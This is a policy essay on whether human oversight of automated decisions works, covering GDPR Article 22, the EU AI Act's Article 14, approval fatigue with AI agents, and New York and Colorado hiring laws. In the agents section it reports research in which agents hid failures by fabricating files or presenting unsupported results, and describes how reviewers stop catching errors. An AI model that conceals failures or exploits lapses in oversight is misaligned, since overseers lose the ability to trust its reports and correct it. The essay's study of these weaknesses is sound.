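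Contestability requires that the person affected know that AI played a part, understand enough to challenge the decision and have somewhere effective to take the challenge. This adds to the four conditions for effective oversight, which all describe the overseer. Even with an excellent loan officer, OQ could still have been unable to contest her score, because SCHUFA wouldn't tell her what had produced it.

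The European Commission has also proposed changing Article 22. Its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025 would clarify that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The proposed wording keeps the word "solely".

### Ben Green's case against relying on reviewers

The guidelines, the rulings and the UK test are all meant to make organisations use better reviewers. Ben Green, an American researcher on algorithms in government, doubts that this can work. In a 2022 paper he examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) lists the three approaches he found: restricting solely automated decisions, emphasising human discretion and requiring meaningful human input. Article 22 takes the first approach, Spain's policy of letting police officers overrule VioGén takes the second, and the UK test takes the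 third.

Green argues that all of these depend on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The research he reviews suggests that they can't do so reliably. If he is right, requiring oversight makes a faulty system look safe without making it safe. An agency can then adopt a system that the public would otherwise have rejected, and when the system harms someone, the agency can blame the reviewer who approved the decision. This makes the reviewer a moral crumple zone in a job that the law helped to create.

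His alternative is to require an agency to explain, before it uses an algorithm, why the algorithm is suitable for the decision. If the agency proposed to rely on human oversight, it would also have to provide evidence that people can do the specific job it gives them. The public would have a chance to examine the case. An agency that couldn't produce the evidence would have to change the system or do without it.

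Green's approach would have required Uber to explain how its reviewers affected the outcome, and what they knew, before it deactivated anyone. Uber emailed one of the drivers about the accusation on 4 August 2020. The appeal court ruled two years and eight months later, in April 2023, and was the first court to find that Uber couldn't explain either point. Green's approach would also have helped drivers who never went to court.

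Green was writing about government agencies, and a private company has no legislature or public meeting to persuade, so a regulator would have to judge its evidence. An organisation that wants to use a system will tend to write a favourable justification. Tests before use may also overstate how well reviewers check, because people tend to check less once the trial is over. The organisation would have to repeat the tests, especially after changing the software or the reviewers' workload.

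Green's argument also does not show that reviewers achieve nothing. Michigan's fraud accusations were wrong less often when a human took part, though many were still wrong.

### Appeal and dignity

The best reply to Green is that catching errors is only one of the roles Crootof and colleagues identify for a human. The rights in Article 22 to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest a decision are valuable partly for other reasons. Someone accused of fraud may want another person to hear their account and explain the outcome, even if that person upholds the software's decision.

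An appeal can also improve accuracy by adding information that routine review lacks. A clerk who checks every refusal usually works from the same file the software used, while an applicant may know that an unpaid debt belongs to somebody with the same name. Applicants also select the cases worth examining, though imperfectly, since some people with good grounds never appeal.

This is a strong argument for keeping human review after a decision, but it doesn't justify limiting the protection to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A clerk who confirms a refusal before the applicant hears of it hasn't heard the applicant's side, so the clerk's involvement serves neither appeal nor dignity, yet it may be enough to remove the applicant's right to both. A later hearing helps only if the official conducting it can reverse the refusal once the applicant has explained the mistaken debt.

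Green's proposal is compatible with a right of appeal. The law could require a lender both to show in advance that its scoring system works and to give each refused applicant an explanation and a hearing. Article 22 could support this if its protections depended on how much the software influenced the decision, as in the SCHUFA ruling, and still applied when a clerk was added. The drawback is that the law would cover many more decisions, including some in which software gives useful advice to a person who really does decide. Lawmakers could limit the prohibition to decisions that software effectively makes, and give everyone whose case it strongly influenced the right to an explanation and an appeal.

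## The EU AI Act: a duty to make oversight effective

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems effectively. These include software that ranks job applicants or assesses whether someone will repay a loan. The duty applies whether or not a person takes part in each decision, so an organisation can't avoid it by adding a clerk, the way it might avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. But the Act sets no test of effectiveness, and its rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

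### What Article 14 requires

The Act divides the work between a provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed, and a deployer, which uses it. If a software company sells a hiring tool to a supermarket, the company is the provider and the supermarket is the deployer.

Most of the European Commission's *Article 14* concerns the provider, who must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The amount of oversight must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider can build safeguards into the system, such as a warning about unusual results, or specify safeguards for the deployer to carry out, such as a second review of doubtful cases.

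The provider must also supply the system in a form that enables its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults and unexpected results
- remain aware that they may rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
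- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt, with a "stop" button or something similar

A recruiter using the hiring tool might need to know that it handles career breaks badly, what a score of 70 means, and how to put a rejected applicant back on the shortlist.

Most of this list matches Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight. Being able to override and stop the system gives the overseer causal power, and being able to understand it and interpret its output gives epistemic access. Nothing in the list covers fitting intentions, another of their conditions. A recruiter whose bonus depends on filling posts quickly could have all five abilities but little reason to use them. The list also doesn't mention time, and a recruiter with ten seconds per applicant can't interpret much.

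Article 14 names automation bias and treats it as a particular concern when a system makes recommendations to a person who then decides. But overseers only have to be able to "remain aware" of the bias, and people can know about a bias and still have it. A provider could put a warning in the manual and argue that it had complied, without showing that anyone's reviews had improved. It could do more by having the tool withhold its score until the recruiter records an opinion, but Article 14 doesn't specifically require this.

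### Two people for each biometric match

Article 14 is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a camera feed with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The word "separately" matters because a second check catches fewer mistakes when it depends on the first. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 30 percent of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly confirm 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3). If the second checker sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the figure stays at 30 percent. The real figure will probably fall in between, because the same blurred photograph can mislead both checkers.

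The double check also rejects more true matches. If each checker wrongly rejects 5 percent of them, again independently, the deployer will lose 1 − 0.95² = 9.75 percent. That loss may be worth accepting for a system that might identify the wrong person as a suspect.

However, EU or national lawmakers can waive the double check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. In these fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. The rest of Article 14 still applies, but its requirements are much less precise.

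### The deployer's part

Article 26 of the AI Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The supermarket would need to choose someone who understands recruitment and has the authority to overrule the tool. "Support" could reasonably include enough time, though the Act sets no minimum.

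Effective oversight depends on both the software company and the supermarket. Even a well-trained recruiter can't reconsider rejected applicants whom the software company has hidden, and a well-designed override button won't help if the supermarket reprimands staff for using it. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, argues more generally that this person "needs a real job".

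Lawmakers have weakened a more general training duty. The Act used to require all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now requires them to take measures to support that understanding, but not to guarantee any particular level. The separate duty in Article 26 covers the people who oversee high-risk systems.

### When the duties begin

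The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU postponed them by publishing the amending regulation in its Official Journal. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among these uses. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, the rules will apply from 2 August 2028.

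The EU explained that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The amendments also allow the European Commission to limit Article 14 for some regulated products if other EU safety laws protect people at least as well.

Some older systems may stay outside the rules for much longer. If a provider has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This means companies don't have to rebuild products they designed under earlier law. But it also gives them a reason to release systems before the deadline and avoid significant design changes afterwards, even changes that would make the systems easier to oversee.

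### A human in the process or an effective human

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that are "solely" automated, and many people read it as requiring a human in the loop. Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 of the AI Act instead requires a person who is prepared and able to correct the system. That person doesn't have to approve each decision. A monitor who understands the system and can stop it may therefore satisfy the Act better than a clerk who clicks "approve" on every case.

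A lender that uses high-risk software to assess loan applications has to satisfy both laws, and they can lead to different answers:

| Arrangement | Article 22 of the GDPR | Article 14 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Software refuses loans by itself, while a trained monitor watches and can reverse refusals | Solely automated, so the lender needs an exception | Can be satisfied |
| A clerk approves every refusal without reading the file | Has a human in the process, but a court may call the role symbolic | Not satisfied by the clerk |
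| A loan officer examines each file and can depart from the score | Probably not solely automated | Can be satisfied |

The two laws differ less in practice than in wording. Regulators and courts have read Article 22 of the GDPR to mean that symbolic human involvement does not count, as a court in Amsterdam did in a case against Uber. Article 14 of the AI Act requires less than the word "effectively" suggests, because the provider has to enable people to oversee the system but does not have to show that they correct its mistakes. If a capable monitor never looked at the screen, the provider would still comply, though the deployer might have broken its own duties.

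Baum and Laux point out that an overseer can intervene in the software's output and can also change the screen a clerk works from, the organisation of the work or the clerk's role. For instance, a supervisor who notices that a clerk has approved 200 refusals in ten minutes could send the files to someone else. The supervisor would then be doing more than the clerk to achieve the aim of Article 14, without personally deciding any of the 200 cases.

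The arrangement is harder to justify when the clerk and the overseer are the same person, because that person would have to notice their own carelessness. Baum and Laux treat this as a problem for designers to solve. They also distinguish people who judge independently of a machine from people who judge through it. A radiologist can examine a scan and compare conclusions with the software. A surgeon who sees a patient's internal structures through a digital overlay may work better with it, but can't easily check it without a separate view of those structures.

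### Who must prove it, and by what measure

The provider must assess whether its system meets the requirements before putting it on the market. Of the high-risk uses the Act lists, only biometrics may currently involve an outside assessment body. The company that sells the hiring tool will therefore judge for itself whether recruiters can oversee it effectively, without knowing how many applications each recruiter will handle or how a manager will react to overrides. The deployer has this information but usually knows less about the software.

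*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) finds that it is difficult to set clear standards for when oversight is effective, or when an overseer recognises automation bias or understands a system's limits well enough. A quiz could show that a recruiter knows what automation bias is, but not whether the recruiter will resist it at work.

Technical standards are meant to fill this gap. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to have met the corresponding legal requirement. The standard will therefore largely determine what "effective" means. Providers can comply while the oversight stays ceremonial if the standard requires only a stop button, a training course and a paragraph about bias. Requiring a trial in which overseers face known errors would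 make providers find out how many of those errors people catch. In the meantime, AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, has published a guide to complying with Article 14.

#### The Dagstuhl framework

In 2025, researchers in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law discussed the problem at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. Gaube and colleagues used those discussions to develop a framework with three ways for oversight to reduce harm, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person recognises a bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, people correct the system's errors and leave its good outputs unchanged, well enough that the two together do better than either would alone.

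These distinctions help because a person can pass one test and fail another. The reviewer who caught 80 of a machine's errors but created 98 new ones would pass a standard that counted only the errors caught, but would fail one that required synergy, because the review made the results worse.

The framework also spreads oversight across several people. Gaube and colleagues give the example of software that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist can correct the software's report on one patient but might never notice a slow decline in its performance, because each error would look isolated. Someone who examines many results over time may notice the decline and have the software retrained. A compliance officer can use patient reports to insist on that retraining.

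This would be a better basis for a standard than a list of on-screen features, but it doesn't provide a pass mark. To measure how far oversight reduces harm, an organisation has to estimate what would have happened without the overseer. This is fairly easy for scans that doctors later confirm, but not for rejected job applicants whose work nobody sees.

#### What a log can prove

The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and deployers to keep the logs. Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that an ordinary log can't show whether a human was able to intervene. It may show that a system refused a loan at 14:03 and that the refusal was permitted. An investigator also needs to know who had the authority to stop the refusal at that moment and how long they had to act.

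Protecting the log against tampering doesn't help if it never contained that information. Janssen plans to test the argument by giving three panels of experts the same cases with increasingly detailed records, but the report contains no results. Even the most detailed record would show only that the person had an opportunity to intervene, not how well they used it.

### AI agents and the limits of attention

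Oversight is hardest to arrange for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and decide along the way which files to edit, messages to send or payments to make. Article 14 covers an agent only if its use is high-risk, which would include screening job applicants but usually not writing software. Arranging oversight poses the same practical problem whether or not the article applies.

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions an hour and a careful review of each takes 30 seconds:

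200 × 30 seconds = 6,000 seconds = 100 minutes

The agent therefore needs 100 minutes of human attention for every hour it works. One person reviewing without a break could check 120 actions an hour, or 60 percent of them. To check all 200, that person could spend only 18 seconds on each. The employer could assign two reviewers, but those two people might do the job faster themselves. If the agent has to wait for approval before every action, a single careful reviewer slows it from 200 actions an hour to 120.

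Even a complete review could miss the most serious problem. Janssen describes a company in which one agent is allowed to read confidential information about a planned deal and another is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. The company breaks its own rules only if the deal information reaches the traders, and a reviewer who sees one action at a time can't tell whether that has happened.

#### Why people approve

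Many agents ask the user for permission before they act. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention to them. Users are also supposed to look for reasons to stop the agent, even though they want it to finish their task.

As with the Spanish police, a high approval rate wouldn't by itself prove that users had stopped paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest more informative signs, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's actions become more complex. A user who stops asking for more information when the stakes rise has probably stopped reviewing the agent's actions.

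Their larger argument is that "oversight degrades the overseer". A programmer who supervises an agent writes less code and so gradually loses the skill needed to recognise bad code. A beginner may never acquire that skill. Programmers also lose track of what the agent is doing, which makes it harder to step in. Bainbridge described this irony in 1983, but with agents it also affects people who don't think of themselves as operators.

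Mitchell and colleagues describe another danger, one that older machines did not pose. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback. If they count a tired user's approval as evidence of good work, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve. Users would then see less of what they need to judge the next request. An agent might also learn which failures people tend to miss. In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, agents concealed failures by fabricating files or presenting unsupported results.

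The evidence is stronger for parts of this argument than for the whole. Research on other kinds of automation supports the claim that people lose skill and attention. For agents, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on programmers' own accounts of boredom, and on a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. They also cite initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, which is a very different task from supervising an agent at work. They call for research on how these abilities decline in different workplaces. The feedback loop is plausible, but they present it only as a possibility.

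Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives the user something to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a long plan already under way. People could still learn which requests deserve attention, but that would protect them only against the kinds of mistakes they had learned to expect, and agents are changing quickly.

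Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and records would help, but not that they would solve the problem, because an explanation can be wrong and a tired user may not read it. They also propose changes to the reviewer's job. An employer could give reviewers breaks, rotate them between tasks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and bar anyone who benefits from approval from approving an agent's work. It could also plant known errors in the agent's output and take reviewers who miss them off duty for rest or more training.

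Planting errors comes closest to measuring the catch rate directly. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is also workplace surveillance, and that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. Reviewers who know their employer counts missed errors may start rejecting good work to be safe, so the employer would also have to count false overrides.

#### Setting limits before the agent runs

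If nobody can review every action, a person might do better to decide in advance what the agent may do. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea with the example of a research group leader whose agent handles her correspondence. The agent sorts messages, drafts replies and schedules meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. Reviewing each one would take up most of the time the agent was supposed to save, but if she only read summaries afterwards, she might learn too late that it had told a journalist about unpublished work.

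Baum and colleagues propose that the person overseeing an agent first specify its rules, constraints and values, and when it must come back to her. The agent works within them. Afterwards she inspects what it did and its reasons, and revises the rules for the next round. Managers already treat capable employees in much the same way, but an employee gradually learns what matters to the organisation and can ask when a rule seems not to fit. Baum and colleagues argue that an agent needs these broader aims stated explicitly, because it may follow every narrow instruction and still miss the purpose behind them.

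Limits of this kind would make the earlier example manageable. Suppose the rules send 20 of the 200 hourly actions to a person and let the other 180 proceed. At 30 seconds each, the 20 reviews take 10 minutes. The reviewer could also check nine of the other 180 at random, adding 4.5 minutes. The total is 14.5 minutes an hour instead of 100, and the random checks give some indication of what the rules miss.

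The limits move the difficulty to the start, when the group leader has to set them. She may forget to mention unpublished work, or write a sensible rule that becomes a crude filter in the software. Later, the agent may break the rule, or she may miss the breach when she inspects the records. Baum and colleagues class these as failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, and argue that different people are responsible for different failures. For example, a programmer who turned a good rule into a bad filter has made a different mistake from a manager who never wrote the rule.

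They also argue that the person who sets the limits must answer to others for what the agent does, even when she is not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. This is reasonable if it means she has to explain her choices and respond to the people affected. Blaming her for failures she could not have foreseen would be unfair, because it would create another moral crumple zone.

Setting limits on a system probably wouldn't be enough to satisfy Article 14, which requires that people be able to monitor the system, override its output and stop it while it is in use. Baum and colleagues would keep these powers, and their rules specify when the agent must hand a decision to a person. They consider the approach arguably compatible with the Act. Baum and Laux count limits as oversight only if someone can afterwards examine how the system behaves and revise the limits, which are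 otherwise just part of its design.

### The financial regulators' alternative

Banks have run into the same problem of scale. In February 2026, firms told the Bank of England that the human-in-the-loop model was breaking down as AI spread (Jakubowski, 2026, *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*). Generative AI and agents were moving into core processes, which strained the firms' existing controls.

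Some regulators seem willing to give up a person in every loop. In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, had suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important. In June, the Board consulted on 12 "sound practices" for adopting AI, aimed at senior managers, according to Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026).

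A good argument for this approach is that a senior manager can delay a system, withdraw it or pay for more reviewers, while a clerk who approves its outputs cannot. If the manager has to answer for the results, the bank has a reason to find out whether its oversight works, whereas requiring a person in every loop may give it a reason to blame the clerk.

The UK already holds named senior managers responsible for their parts of a financial firm, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard doesn't think this system is enough for AI. Firms sometimes use AI tools to replace human decisions altogether, and the tools are increasingly able to make those decisions autonomously. Even if a manager takes every sensible precaution, a tool might still treat a customer unreasonably. Holding the manager to account afterwards would not by itself correct the decision, which the manager might not hear about for months.

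Other demands from financial regulators suggest they still want people to be able to understand and stop these systems. Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) reports that an official at the European Banking Authority wants human bankers always to be able to explain to customers and regulators how they use AI. In September Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called for an AI kill switch (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). Such a switch could limit the damage from an obvious failure, but it would do little for a customer whose loan the software wrongly refused while everything else appeared normal.

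In the EU, a bank won't be able to replace human oversight with senior managers' accountability for the high-risk systems that the new rules cover. If it uses such a system to score consumers' credit after December 2027, it will need people who can understand the scores and override them. Those people could monitor the system and examine selected cases, since Article 14 doesn't require them to approve every loan.

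## Hiring software in New York City and Colorado

The EU's rules for hiring software will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, but two American laws deal with the same problem sooner. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software only if it does most of the deciding, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. Under Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, the state instead presumes that the software's score influenced the decision if a recruiter saw it, and an employer who disagrees has to produce evidence.

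### New York's exemption for human judgement

Under Local Law 144, an employer who uses an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year and publish a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity:

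impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 10 percent of the men and 7 percent of the women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American employment regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool. The audit doesn't examine what recruiters do with the tool's output.

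The recruiter's role matters earlier, when the employer works out whether the law applies. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion by producing a score, classification or recommendation. Software that only stores CVs or contacts candidates isn't covered, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an IT company's guide. A natural reading of "substantially assist" would include a ranking that a recruiter consults for every vacancy.

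The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, interpreted it much more narrowly in its final rules of April 2023. Under those rules, a tool substantially assists or replaces discretion only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, such as a person's judgement.

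If an employer gives equal weight to a software score and an interviewer's score, the tool normally falls outside the law because its score doesn't outweigh the interviewer's. If the employer raises the software's share to 51 percent, the law applies. Many employers have no written weights because the recruiter looks at everything and forms an impression, so an outsider can't calculate which factor counted most.

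An employer that decides its tool is exempt doesn't have to tell anyone or explain why. Giving a person some part in the decision can remove the employer's duties, even if that person never disagrees with the software, as with the "solely automated" test in European data protection law.

### Missing audits and weak enforcement

*Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster and colleagues, looked at how employers responded in the law's first months. For the study, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the audits and notices the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices from 13 (about 3 percent).

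These numbers are hard to interpret, as the study's title suggests. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such software, may have concluded that its recruiters make the decisions, or may be breaking the law, and the public can't tell which. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. That might mean the tools were fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason to conclude that the law didn't cover them.

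The city agency was not much better informed. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit in December 2025 that called the agency's enforcement "ineffective". RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the agency had found one. The comptroller's announcement, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said the agency had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or publish audits. It added that applicants often don't know that software has screened them, so they are unlikely to complain.

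The agency promised to adopt most of the audit's 13 recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In January 2026, DLA Piper advised employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. More inspections would help find employers who hide their use of a covered tool, but would do less about employers who sincerely believe the law doesn't cover them because a recruiter glances at the list. The 2023 rules let employers make that judgement.

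### Colorado's presumption

Colorado passed its first AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. In April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI challenged it in federal court, and the US Department of Justice intervened in support of xAI (Holland & Knight, 2026). On 14 May the governor signed a narrower replacement, which Byte Back (2026) describes as centred on transparency and disclosure.

The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers software that "materially influences" important decisions in employment and several other fields, including lending and housing. An output does this if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. It does not have to outweigh the recruiter's judgment. The August 2026 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service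 Rules* (2026) gives the example of an employer that weights a software score equally with its interviewers' scores. That employer has to tell an unsuccessful candidate that it did so. In New York City, the same employer probably would not have to tell the candidate anything.

The Attorney General, Phil Weiser, adopted rules for applying the law on 19 November, though they were not yet final in early December. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the main provisions. The state presumes that an output materially influenced a decision if it ranks, scores, classifies or makes a recommendation about a person, and the employer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process".

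The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. The evidence can show that this person:

- independently reviewed substantial information other than the software's output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority to carry out their own review
- had the expertise to judge the subject

The employer can also point to a decision that went against the output. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, agreement between the output and the final decision was part of the August draft's test for applying the presumption. In the November wording that Staney quotes, the presumption applies without that agreement, and the employer has to raise any disagreement as evidence.

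In one of the rules' examples, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. If the manager instead hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer has no evidence to rebut the presumption. Staney quotes the law firm Fisher Phillips as saying that, under the adopted rules, a statement that a human made the final call is not by itself a rebuttal.

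The presumption determines only whether the law applies. Failing to rebut it doesn't mean that an employer has discriminated against anyone or broken any rule. The employer must then give notices, explain rejections and offer a human review, and it can choose to do all this without arguing about what its recruiter did. Colorado therefore doesn't forbid ceremonial review of a ranked list, but it removes the legal advantage that such a review can bring in New York.

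The law excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review, as long as they produce no ranking, recommendation or other inference that influences the outcome. But a summary that leaves out an applicant's best qualification could lead to a rejection just as a low score could. Employers who dislike the presumption may start asking vendors for summaries instead of rankings.

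### Three hundred applicants

Suppose an employer receives 300 applications for one job. Software ranks them, and the recruiter sees the full list, opens the top 20, interviews five people and hires one.

In New York the employer first decides for itself whether the ranking outweighed every other factor. The ranking was the only factor for the 280 people whose applications nobody opened, so the law should apply. The employer might reply that the ranking only set the reading order, that the recruiter was free to read further down the list, and that the interviews mattered most in the final choice. This argument is weak, because the applicant ranked 150th was eliminated before any interviews. But the employer can act on it without anyone's approval, and the city would have to find the case and show that the ranking was decisive before it could penalise the employer. If the law does apply, the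 employer must have an audit done, publish a summary and give advance notice, but it doesn't have to open more than the first 20 applications.

Colorado presumes that the ranking influenced all 299 rejections, because the recruiter saw it. The employer can't rebut this presumption for the 280 unopened applications, since nobody considered any other information about those applicants. It may be able to rebut it for the 19 applicants whose applications the recruiter read and rejected, but this would hardly be worth the effort, because an employer that already has to send 280 explanations can send 19 more with little extra work.

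The result depends on how the recruiter works. The reading times below assume two minutes for each application.

| What the recruiter does | Reading time | New York City | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires the first name on the list without reading anything | None | Law applies | Employer can't rebut the presumption |
| Opens the top 20 | 40 minutes | Law should apply, but the employer may conclude that it doesn't | Employer can't rebut it for the other 280 |
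| Reads all 300 with the ranking in view | 10 hours | Law doesn't apply if another criterion counts at least as much and the ranking overrules nobody | Employer can rebut it with evidence of the review |
| Reads all 300 and records an opinion before seeing the ranking | 10 hours | Same as above | Employer probably has its best evidence |

The last method also guards against automation bias, but it takes ten hours, so the software saves the employer almost no time.

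### A second review after rejection

If the Colorado law applies, the employer must post a notice that it uses the software. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, it must describe in plain language what part the software played. The applicant can then ask for a human review. The employer must acknowledge the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. According to Staney, AI "may not assist" in the review under the rules.

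The statute sets a higher standard for the reviewer than most laws do. The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, be trained for the task, consider the primary evidence, and know the software's limitations and the main factors behind its output. The reviewer must also "not default to the system output". These requirements cover causal power and epistemic access, two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight.

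The review may come too late for a job applicant. An applicant who learns of a rejection on day 30 and asks for a review the same day may wait until day 75, by which time someone else could have been in the job for weeks. The review could still correct a mistake in the applicant's data before the next vacancy.

The employer also only has to offer the review "to the extent commercially reasonable". If one in ten of the 280 unread applicants asked for a review, the 28 reviews would take a recruiter seven hours at 15 minutes each, compared with 40 minutes for the original reading. An employer with thousands of applicants might call that commercially unreasonable. Before the state published its rules, the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins listed high-volume hiring among the many questions the phrase left open.

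The explanation sent to the applicant could also become a formality. In one sample from the August draft, an employee learns that software assessed her for promotion and that the decision "was reviewed by two human reviewers". She also learns the main reasons for the outcome, but not whether the reviewers read her file or only the software's recommendation. According to Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, asked the state in October to require records of what reviewers considered. Such records could show the employee whether the reviewers did more than sign off on the decision.

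### Why the burden of proof matters

In both places, the important facts are about how the recruiter handled the application, and the employer controls nearly all the evidence. An applicant can't know whether a recruiter spent two minutes on an application or never opened it. If the city has to prove that the software decided, an employer with no records is in a strong position, but under Colorado's presumption the same employer loses on that issue.

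Courts and regulators have used this method before, requiring the side with the evidence to produce it or accept the consequences. The Amsterdam appeal court ruled against Uber largely because the company couldn't show what its reviewers had done. In July 1994, after failing to prove that Benetton had used a forbidden program, the FIA announced that it would assume any such program in a car was there to be used.

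A presumption helps only after somebody starts an investigation. An employer in Colorado could post no notice and send no explanations, as employers in New York could. Rejected applicants can't sue under the new law, because only the Attorney General can enforce it. If he thinks a violation can be corrected, he must first give the employer 60 days to correct it, unless it was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the work in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra full-time employee. The law will be in force for only half of that year, but New York's experience suggests that a regulator with few staff will miss most violations.

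Even that enforcement may start late. Staney reports that a court order in xAI's case bars the state from enforcing the law until two weeks after the judge rules.

### Employers' objections

Employers complain first about cost. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado had published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs. He asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Colorado adopted the rules six weeks before they were to take effect, and offered only a statement that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". The complaint about timing is fair. Small employers have the most reason to make it, because the law has no exemption for size and also covers nonprofits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

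The cost of the review is a weaker objection. An employer that says its recruiters decide should already be paying them to read applications, so the law adds only the cost of recording their review. One that doesn't want to pay for that reading can accept that the law applies and send the explanations.

Crenshaw also argued that the presumption goes further than the statute. The legislature required an output to be a real factor and to affect the outcome, whereas the rules presume both if somebody saw the output. The presumption will sometimes be wrong, since a recruiter can look at a score and ignore it. But the statute expressly allows the Attorney General to create presumptions, and the employer is the one who can show that the recruiter ignored the score.

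The technology trade group CCIA (2026) wanted Colorado's rules to be closer to California's, which also take effect on 1 January 2027. California regulates software that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decisions. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the rules don't apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who only clicks "approve" would not meet these conditions, so California requires more of the human than New York does, though the conditions don't mention review time. California also exempts some hiring tools from its duty to offer an opt-out or a human appeal, if they only assess ability to do the job and don't unlawfully discriminate.

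Another worry is that the evidence will also become a formality. The law firm Seyfarth warned that, judging by the August draft, employers might need "significantly more compliance infrastructure" than the statutes alone suggest. Vendors could easily add a box for recruiters to tick, confirming that they independently reviewed the application and had enough time, but this would prove no more than the signature it replaced.

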